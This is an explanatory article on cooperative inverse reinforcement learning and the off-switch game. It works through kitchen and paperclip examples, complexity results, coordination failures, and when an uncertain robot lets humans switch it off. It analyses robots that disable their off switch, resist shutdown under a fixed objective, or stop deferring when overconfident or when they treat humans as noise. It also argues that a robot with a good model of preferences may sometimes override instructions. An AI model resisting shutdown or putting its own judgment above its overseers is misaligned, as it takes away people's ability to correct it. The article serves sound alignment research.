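# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: what the full game costs and what simpler versions keep

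## Background: decision problems with hidden information

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an "assistance game", is a mathematical model of a human and a robot who share a goal that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an autonomous system pursue what the people around it value. In an exact solution of the game, the robot has reasons to learn from the human and, under some conditions, to accept correction. Finding that solution takes a lot of computation, and researchers have proposed a series of versions that need less.

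### The wrong objective

People usually build an optimising machine by writing down an objective for it to maximise, and they often write down the wrong one. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat the warning and give two examples, King Midas and a vacuum robot from a standard AI textbook. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. The robot is working correctly, because this policy maximises the objective its designer wrote.

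Economists study a related difficulty, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has their own desires. A robot has no such desires, and its designers could program in the correct reward function if they could state it. On this view, misalignment in AI comes entirely from a gap in information. This strong claim explains why the 2016 proposal is a game in which the players have different information.

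One remedy is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the robot works out the objective by watching people. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, distinguishes IRL from behavioural cloning, which copies what the demonstrator did. IRL looks for the hidden objective behind the behaviour, and an objective can carry over to new conditions. In one of the survey's examples, a four-legged robot that had learned a reward function from expert demonstrations could plan its footsteps on different terrain.

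Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using plain IRL for alignment. First, the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own. If it inferred from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would want coffee itself, which is no use to the person. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, but doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching a robot about coffee would show it where the spare beans are and explain what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The robot might also ask about an unfamiliar button or try making a cup itself. Plain IRL doesn't account for this teaching and active learning because it assumes the robot only watches the person do the task.

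### Markov decision processes

Take a kitchen robot that helps a human make dinner. Dinner is either soup or curry, and both start from the same chopped vegetables.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent acting over a series of steps in a world it sees completely. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

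Suppose for now that the robot knows the human wants soup. The states are *vegetables whole*, *vegetables chopped* and *dinner served*, and the robot can chop, cook soup, cook curry or wait. Cooking soup from chopped vegetables earns 10. Everything else earns 0, and cooking either meal ends the task.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state (and, when the number of steps is limited, to each time). Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, chopping and then cooking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the start. A robot that first idles for a step gets 8.1. The best achievable value of each state obeys the Bellman equation:

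V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], summing over the next states s′.

An algorithm can compute these values backwards from the end. The value is 10 when the vegetables are chopped, so it is 9 when they are whole. The algorithm computes one number per state (or per state and time), which is why MDPs of moderate size are easy to solve.

### Beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose agent cannot see the whole state and receives observations that depend on it. In the kitchen, the robot now doesn't know which meal the human wants. This hidden part of the state is the reward parameter θ, and the set of its possible values is Θ, here {soup, curry}. The robot can watch the human take either rice or bread from the cupboard. In this example, a human who wants curry takes rice 88% of the time, and one who wants soup takes rice 27% of the time, since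 some people eat soup with rice.

The robot's belief b is its probability distribution over θ. After an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = P(o | θ) b(θ) / Σ P(o | θ′) b(θ′), summing over all θ′ in Θ.

Let the robot start at 0.5 for each meal, and let the human take the rice. For curry the numerator is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44, and for soup it is 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum, 0.575, gives a belief of about 0.77 in curry and 0.23 in soup. (Were the hidden quantity able to change, the robot would also have to pass its old belief through the transition probabilities. Here θ stays put for the whole evening.)

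For a single agent, the belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next choice. A policy can therefore map beliefs to actions, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. But even with two meals, the probability of curry can be any number from 0 to 1, so no algorithm can list all the states and compute a value for each.

The robot can also use its belief to calculate the value of information. Suppose the vegetables are chopped and the human is about to open the cupboard. If the robot cooks at once, it has an even chance of picking the right meal, for an expected reward of 5. If it waits one step and then cooks the more likely meal, it is right with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.805, for a discounted expected reward of about 7.2. Waiting is better, even though the reward function gives no reward for observation itself.

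### Two agents who see different things

So far the human has been part of the environment, a source of rice and bread at fixed rates. A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) makes every participant a decision-maker. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) defines it as a problem in which each agent has its own actions and private observations, while the transitions and a single shared reward depend on what all the agents do. A local policy maps one agent's history of observations to an action. The task is to find the joint policy, one local policy per agent, with the highest expected reward. This planning is done centrally and in advance, and the agents then act separately. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents in which the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ.

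When agents have private observations, a belief about the state is generally no longer an adequate summary of what an agent has observed. Suppose only the human has heard which meal the guests prefer, and only the robot can see that the rice is running out. The robot's best action depends on what the human will do, which depends on what the human has heard and on how the human expects the robot to behave. A probability distribution over the state of the kitchen does not capture all of this. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a Dec-POMDP generally has no equivalent of the single estimate that lets a lone agent condense its history. Policies must therefore depend on whole histories. With two possible observations per step, an agent can face 2,046 different histories over ten steps, and if it has two actions to choose from, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶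 possible local policies.

One way to make the problem smaller is to fix one player's policy and find the other player's best response, which is the policy that earns the most reward given the fixed one. If the human's policy is fixed at the 88% and 27% above, the robot's best response is to wait and then cook the likelier meal, which we already found by solving only a POMDP.

Two policies can, however, be best responses to each other and still make a bad pair. Suppose rice and bread go equally well with both meals, the human picks between them at random, and the robot ignores the choice and cooks soup straight away. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, because the robot can learn nothing from a random pick and the human cannot influence a robot that ignores the choice. They earn 5. If they had agreed beforehand that rice means curry and bread means soup, the robot would have waited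 one step and always cooked the right meal, and they would have earned 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal policy pair as the best the two could choose if they coordinated perfectly before the human learns θ, and they leave open how two independent actors would reach it.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An MDP solver computes behaviour from a reward function. IRL does the reverse, using measurements of an actor's behaviour to infer the reward function the actor is optimising. There is usually more than one answer, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Some algorithms choose one of them by a heuristic, while Bayesian versions keep a belief over all of them. The robot that watched the cupboard was already doing a simple form of Bayesian IRL, but without an account of where the 88% and the 27% came from.

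The usual account is that the human is Boltzmann-rational, choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), summing over the available actions a′.

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, for a human whose reward parameter is θ. The number β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the human picks the better action. Suppose rice is worth 3 and bread 1 to someone who wants curry, while bread is worth 2 and rice 1 to someone who wants soup. These rewards are added to the 10 for dinner, and the robot cannot affect them. With β = 1, the curry-lover takes rice with probability e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88 and the soup-lover with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27. The curry-lover takes the wrong item less often because doing so loses 2 units of reward, compared with 1 for the soup-lover.

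At β = 0 the human picks at random and the robot learns nothing from watching. As β grows without limit, the human always takes the better item, which also hides some information, because a person who mildly prefers rice and a person who would be miserable without it behave identically. At moderate β, their different error rates would tell them apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who write λ for this parameter, found the effect in a simulated navigation task where the human chose demonstrations in order to teach. When the robot assumed an intermediate λ, its reward came closest to that of a robot that knew θ.

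### What it means for a problem to be hard

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, such as whether some policy earns at least K, by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives the example of whether 300 Facebook users are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In NEXP, the proof of a "yes" and the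 time needed to check it may both be exponential in the input's length. Each class includes the ones before it. P and NEXP provably differ, but whether P and NP differ was still an open question in December 2026.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time without changing the answer, which is called a reduction. It is *complete* if it also belongs to the class. For planning over a limited number of steps (fewer than the number of states), solving an MDP is P-complete and solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Bernstein and colleagues proved that solving a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete. Dec-POMDPs therefore have no polynomial-time algorithm, and solving them most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

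Their proof starts from a tiling problem already known to be NEXP-complete. The problem is to decide whether an n-by-n grid can be filled using given types of tile, under rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. Because the input gives n in binary, the grid is exponentially larger than its description. The proof turns this problem into a Dec-POMDP in which each agent sees one of two randomly chosen grid positions and names a tile for it. The pair loses a point if the two tiles could not belong to one legal tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can avoid ever losing a point only if both their policies follow the same complete, legal tiling. Such policies exist exactly when the tiling problem has a solution.

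The direction of a reduction determines what it proves. Turning the puzzle into a Dec-POMDP shows that Dec-POMDPs are at least as hard as the puzzle. Turning a new problem into a Dec-POMDP would show only that the new problem is no harder than Dec-POMDPs, and it might be far easier. An algorithm's running time is even weaker evidence of hardness. A hardness proof covers every possible algorithm, but if one planner takes exponential time, someone may still find a faster one.

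"NP-hard" also does not mean "needs exponential time". Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, does need exponential time. 3-SAT asks whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be made true. This assumption, called the exponential time hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026, when OpenAI published an algorithm that is faster than exponential. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman. It makes no practical difference even for 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. All these classes describe the worst case, and Fortnow points out in Computational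 Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

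## The CIRL game and what it asks of the robot

How hard a planning problem is depends on exactly what it contains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game by listing its parts:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot, and R on its own is the reward function.

| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | vegetables whole, vegetables chopped, dinner served |
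| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to each player | human: take rice, take bread; robot: chop, cook soup, cook curry, wait |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | probability of the next state, given both actions | chopping turns whole vegetables into chopped ones |
| Θ | possible values of the reward parameter θ | soup, curry |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward, the same for both players | 10 for the right dinner, plus a little for rice or bread |
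| P₀(s₀, θ) | probability of each starting state and θ | vegetables whole, each meal with probability 0.5 |
| γ | discount factor | 0.9 |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, they see the current state, choose their actions at the same time, and then see each other's action. Both receive the same reward, and T determines the next state. θ stays the same throughout the game.

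The robot's actions earn rewards that it does not observe. Its policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions, and the human's policy may depend on that history and on θ. If the robot could observe rewards, it could cook one dinner and infer θ from the reward.

Later work changes these rules. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) let the human move first in each step, so the robot can respond at once. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that both players see the whole state. They prove that an assistant with exactly the human's goals must then sometimes choose an action that lets the human see less of the world. One reason is that the assistant can use its choice to communicate something only it knows.

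An optimal policy pair is one that maximises the expected discounted reward:

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ], summing over the time steps t.

The expectation is taken over θ as well as over chance events in the world, so an optimal policy pair does best on average over the prior. It may serve a person with rare tastes worse than another pair would.

The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because a better-informed robot earns more of the reward they share, even though the formula doesn't explicitly reward teaching or learning. An earlier model, the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues, also had a helper that was unsure of a person's goal, but it treated the person as part of the environment. The person in that model has no reason to teach because they don't choose a policy.

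### What the robot needs

To play its half of an optimal pair, the robot needs five things.

1. A prior over θ that includes the truth. Under Bayes' rule, a θ whose probability starts at zero stays at zero. If the human wants stew and Θ contains only soup and curry, no amount of watching will help. In the game the prior is correct by definition, since θ comes from P₀. In practice a designer has to write the prior down, and may leave something out. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, studied a robot that follows orders but whose model omits something the person cares about. It goes on making mistakes indefinitely.

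2. A model linking the human's actions to θ. In the game this model is the human's own policy. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the robot's new belief depends on that entire policy as well as on the action it has just seen. Taking rice is evidence for curry only because someone who wanted soup would probably have taken bread.

3. Bayesian updating. The robot revises its belief after each human action. It can then forget the rest of the history, because some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state, θ (for the human) and the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain this result by reducing the game to a POMDP.

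4. Planning that counts future learning. The kitchen robot that waited for the human to open the cupboard expected 7.2 and not 5, and it could find this out only by working through what it would believe, and cook, after each thing the human might do.

5. A convention shared with the human. The robot's reading of an action has to match what the human means by it. The robot cannot secure this by itself, however well it updates and plans.

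### Paperclips and staples

A small example from the 2016 proposal shows how the human's policy and the robot's interpretation of it depend on each other. It has two phases, each a single action. The human makes some office supplies while the robot watches in the learning phase, then the robot makes some alone in the deployment phase.

Each option is written as (paperclips, staples). The human can make (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), and the robot can make (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0). Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is no discounting.

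Suppose first that the human acts as a lone expert, making whatever is worth most at that moment. The human then makes (0, 2) when θ is below ½ and (2, 0) when it is above. At exactly ½ all three options are worth 1, and the human makes (1, 1).

The robot works out its best response from this rule. After seeing (0, 2), it believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere below ½, with a mean of ¼. It will learn nothing more, and the reward is linear in θ, so it can value each option as if θ were ¼. (0, 90) is worth 67.5, (50, 50) is worth 50 and (90, 0) is worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. By symmetry, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing (2, 0). If it sees (1, 1), it concludes that θ is exactly ½ and chooses (50, 50), which is worth 50, while the other two options are worth 45 each.

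Now hold the robot's policy fixed and let the human reconsider. Each human action brings a predictable reply, so the human is really choosing among three combined outputs:

- (0, 2) leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ).
- (1, 1) leads to 51 of each, worth 51.
- (2, 0) leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ.

The human is indifferent between the first two when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92 (about 0.446), and between the second and third when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92 (about 0.554). The human should therefore make (1, 1) whenever θ lies in the interval [41/92, 51/92], whereas a lone expert would do so only at θ = ½.

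When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so the human gives up 0.02 by making (1, 1). The robot then makes (50, 50), worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Expert demonstration is therefore not a best response to a robot that expects an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a theorem that in some games the human's best response to such a robot departs from the behaviour the robot assumes. They add that designers should expect experienced users to depart from it in this way.

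The robot's best replies stay the same when the human adopts the new rule. After (1, 1), it now believes θ lies somewhere in the interval, but the mean is still ½, so (50, 50) remains best. The two policies are best responses to each other and form the optimal pair.

The improvement is tiny. With a lone expert, the total averages 92 × ¾ = 69.00, since it is 92(1 − θ) over the lower half of the range and the upper half gives the same average. The new rule changes the total only inside the interval, where the gain falls linearly from 5 at θ = ½ to zero at either end. Averaged over all θ, the gain is the area of a triangle, ½ × 10/92 × 5, or about 0.27, so the optimal pair earns 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the human could act as an expert and average 1.5. The robot would make (50, 50) whenever θ lay between 4/9 and 5/9 and average 67.78, bringing their total to 69.28.

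So teaching adds 0.4% to the expected reward, even though it recovers nearly all the reward lost to the robot's ignorance. The expert's choice already reveals which half of the range θ is in, and for about 89% of values that is all the robot needs to know. Too much teaching can also lower the reward. If the human made (1, 1) for every θ between ⅓ and ⅔, which looks like a more even use of the three signals, the expected total would fall to 68.11, below the lone expert's. The example proves that expert demonstration can be suboptimal but gives no reason to think the loss is usually large.

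### Demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a larger effect in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot starts from a random square and moves by itself. The reward at a square depends on how close it is to either 3 or 10 fixed points. Each point has a weight between −1 and 1, and these weights make up θ. The robot estimates θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes a roughly expert demonstrator.

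The experiment compared two simulated humans. The expert maximised reward during the demonstration. The instructive human approximated a best response to the robot's learning method, choosing the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) records how much time the path spends near each point, and φ_θ is the average record the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot, weighted by η. In the researchers' example, the expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. The instructive human instead visits both areas of high reward.

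The researchers ran each human on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters and used three measures of error. Regret is the reward that the robot loses in its half of the game by acting on its estimate of θ when it could have acted on the truth. The other two are the KL divergence, which compares the paths implied by the estimated and true rewards, and the distance between the rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell gives the figures in his thesis (lower is better):

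| Measure | 3 points: expert | 3 points: instructive | 10 points: expert | 10 points: instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive human did better on every measure. The gain is far larger than with the paperclips, probably because an expert's path to one good spot gives the robot very little information about the rest of the map. With 10 points, regret fell by almost three-quarters but the distance between rewards fell by only 13%, so the robot acted much better even though its estimate of the reward was still poor. Regret also leaves out any reward the human gave up while demonstrating, which the paperclip totals include. This is the same task in which an intermediate level of assumed rationality worked best.

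These simulated humans knew exactly how the robot learned. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, published at the same 2016 conference, gives evidence that real people teach in a similar way. The researchers asked some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the goals, some routes indicated the right goal more clearly than others. Participants who were showing a partner the goal took the clearer route on an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with about 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

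A second experiment used coloured tiles that were either safe or took away points. Participants who were showing visited a greater variety of safe colours, and some walked in loops over them, which was useful only for communicating. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from these demonstrations than from efficient ones, even though it modelled the demonstrators as ordinary experts.

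### The coordination problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing an optimal policy pair is not the same as solving a CIRL game. The computation chooses both policies together, as though a programmer could install one in the robot and the other in the human. A real designer controls only the robot's policy, and the human may be following a different one.

The office supplies show what can go wrong. Suppose the players reverse the code, so that two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". The human now has to make the less useful item in order to send the message, but this costs at most 2 and the robot's output is worth far more. If the human adjusts the cut-off points to suit (39/88 and 49/88), these two policies are again best responses to each other. The expected totals for each combination are:

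| | Robot reads the usual code | Robot reads the reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Human uses the usual code | 69.27 | 24.80 |
| Human uses the reversed code | 23.87 | 68.28 |

Either code works well if both players use it. If they use different codes, they earn less than half of the 51.50 they would get if the robot ignored the human and always made (50, 50). A robot that misreads the human's signals can therefore do much more harm than one that ignores them.

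Here the usual code is at least slightly better, and an expert would follow it without thinking about the robot. Sometimes nothing singles out one code. Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that must later decide whether to cross lava, after a demonstration in a place where lava makes no difference. The human has several equally good paths. The pair could agree that one path means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad", or agree on the opposite, and both codes would be optimal. As with the rice and bread, the pair could also get stuck with a human who picks at random and a robot that guesses.

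The robot's designer thus has to decide what kind of human to assume. A literal robot assumes that the human acts as if alone, like the expert above. A pragmatic robot assumes a pedagogic human, who chooses actions partly for what they teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption does less damage when it is wrong. Write U(H, R) for the reward that a human policy H and a robot policy R earn together, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot. Then, in any game with a shared payoff,

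U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human. The second holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is a best response to the literal human. So mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher is never worse than the opposite mistake. In the office supplies example, both mistakes are harmless because the literal and pragmatic robots give the same replies, so all of the gain comes from the human's change of policy.

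Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile task, where the robot had to guess which of eight reward functions was true. As expected from the proof, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant.

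One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the participants asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate after such a drop. Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted the teachers' actions more accurately did not help. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring what they want.

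The thesis reports a similar pattern in a simulated kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, where the human's behaviour did not always match the model used to train the robot. When the human taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the human also made random errors. When the human acted as if alone, they made the right dish about 70% of the time, or about 40% with random errors. Hadfield-Menell suggests that teaching is robust here because the human's actions must also help make the dish, which limits how arbitrary their meanings can be. He also studies a task in which the human's actions only inform the robot, and finds that the pair can perform arbitrarily badly if the human and robot assign different meanings to those actions.

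Players who meet repeatedly may be able to learn a convention. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) treat coordination as a separate difficulty from computation and give each player its own learning algorithm. In their version, θ can change from round to round, and the assistant does see the reward after it acts. The human's algorithm uses the values of θ so far to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player. It follows the human's policy and switches to a new pair only rarely. The assistant's algorithm requires no knowledge of the human's plan. It tracks which reply to each human action has recently earned the most reward.

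The researchers compare the players' total reward over T rounds with about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They prove that, with no prior agreement, any shortfall grows no faster than about T^¾. The bound improves to about √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human specify a new policy for the assistant through a string of actions. For 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Whether players can achieve the √T bound without such an agreement is an open question. Both guarantees also require the human to follow the algorithm written for them.

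## Why an uncertain robot defers, and when it stops

The results so far concern how much reward the human and the robot earn together, but the robot's owner will also want to know whether it will let people switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. As Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who proposed CIRL, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the reward can instead give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Researchers call a robot *corrigible* if it lets people switch it off or modify it, though the word has other definitions, such as the human's ability to steer the robot by acting.

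### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a very small CIRL game. The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it, so U plays the part of θ. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act. The robot goes ahead without giving the human a chance to intervene, for example by disabling the off switch. Both players receive U.
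- Ask. The robot announces the action and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, and both receive U, or switches it off, and both receive 0.
- Switch itself off. Both receive 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Asking is then worth E[π(U)U]. A robot that doesn't ask can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and it will take the larger. The incentive to ask, Δ, is the difference:

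Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose the human is rational and allows the action whenever U is at least 0. Then π(U)U equals max{U, 0}, and

Δ = E[max{U, 0}] − max{E[U], 0}

Δ is never negative. For every possible U, max{U, 0} is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, Δ is strictly positive and asking is the only optimal choice. For a robot that would otherwise act, Δ is the probability that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is harmful. For one that would otherwise switch itself off, Δ is the probability that the action is beneficial multiplied by the average benefit when it is beneficial.

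The kitchen robot made the same kind of calculation when it waited for the human to open the cupboard. Asking lets the robot find out whether U is positive before anything irreversible happens, and Δ is the value of that information. If asking doesn't itself reduce the reward, the information can't lower a Bayesian decision-maker's expected reward, because the decision-maker could always ignore it. If the human stops the robot, the robot infers that the action would have been worse than stopping.

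The incentive exists at any level of confidence short of certainty, but it can become very small. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the mean is 0, Δ is about 0.40σ. It falls to 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation above zero, and to 0.008σ when the mean is two above. If the robot is certain of U and the human is rational, Δ = 0 and the robot is indifferent between asking and acting, so any inconvenience in asking would lead it to act.

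### A human who is only noise

The derivation works because the human's answer depends on U. Suppose the robot instead assumes that the human allows the action with probability q, whatever U is. Asking is then worth qE[U], while acting is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Since qE[U] lies between 0 and E[U], asking is never better than the better of the other two options. If E[U] is 8 and q is 0.95, asking is worth 7.6 and acting is worth 8, so the robot has a reason to guard against being switched off.

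Whether the robot defers depends on how it models the human, so a robot that treats a person's decisions as noise won't defer even if the person is perfectly sensible. A designer can still fix the human's policy in advance without causing this problem. The kitchen robot assumed fixed rates for taking rice, but those rates depended on which meal the human wanted, so the human's choice still carried information about θ.

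Uncertainty that the robot can't reduce doesn't give it a reason to defer either. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function behaves as if the reward were the average over its belief. The robot defers only if it is uncertain and the human's actions could resolve some of that uncertainty.

### When the human makes mistakes

Most people are neither perfectly rational nor random. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. The human gives the wrong answer with probability e. If the robot asks, there are four possible outcomes:

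| Value of the action | Human's answer | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | go ahead | p(1 − e) | 10 |
| +10 | switch off | pe | 0 |
| −10 | go ahead | (1 − p)e | −10 |
| −10 | switch off | (1 − p)(1 − e) | 0 |

Asking is therefore worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e). Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). This is at least 0, so the robot never prefers to switch itself off. Subtracting gives

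Δ = 10(1 − p − e)

and the robot asks only when e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the probability that acting would be a mistake, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

With p = 0.9, acting is worth 8. Asking is worth 8.5 if the human errs 5% of the time, 8 at 10%, and 7 at 20%. At a 5% error rate, the human stops a harmful action in 9.5% of cases, which adds 0.95 to the expected reward, and blocks a good one in 4.5% of cases, which subtracts 0.45.

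The rule is this simple only because the possible gain and loss are equal. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the general case using five numbers. These are the probability p that the action is beneficial, its average benefit G when it is, its average harm L when it isn't, and the human's error rates in the two cases, e₊ for beneficial actions and e₋ for harmful ones. It follows from their formula that a robot that would otherwise act should ask when

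(1 − p)(1 − e₋)L > p e₊ G

The left side is the expected harm the human prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit the human blocks. Suppose an action gains 10 in 99% of cases and loses 500 in the other 1%, and the human errs 5% of the time in both kinds of case. Asking then has an expected value of about 9.2, compared with 4.9 for acting without asking. The risk of a rare disaster can therefore justify asking a human who is five times as likely as the robot to be wrong.

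This calculation assumes that error rates don't depend on how much is at stake, but a Boltzmann-rational human errs less often when the stakes are higher. Such a human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). With β = 1, the human errs 27% of the time when the stakes are 1 and about once in 22,000 times when they are 10. Larger stakes increase the loss from each error but make errors much rarer, and the expected loss from the human's error never exceeds about 0.28/β.

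For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The other term is the value of the information in the human's answer. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and is zero if the answer doesn't depend on U.

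A robot shouldn't always defer. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler can't judge, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a related finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people are not perfectly rational, a robot with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every instruction.

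A designer who wants more deference could program the robot to assume that e is zero. The robot would then ask whenever it was uncertain, even if the real human made mistakes. But Freedman and Gleave (2022) warn in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that it would also believe every mistaken approval. Suppose p is 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time. After one approval, the robot should be 93% sure that the action is good. A robot that assumes the human never errs is 100% sure and has no further reason to ask.

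### Beliefs that are too sharp

Approximate methods of updating a belief can have the same effect. Suppose a robot starts at 0.5 and makes one observation that should raise p to 0.8. The human errs 10% of the time, which is below 1 − p = 0.2, so the robot should ask. Asking is worth 7 and acting is worth 6. But if the robot's method counts the observation twice, p rises to 0.94. The human's error rate is now above 1 − p, so the robot acts. It expects a reward of 8.8 but receives 6 on average.

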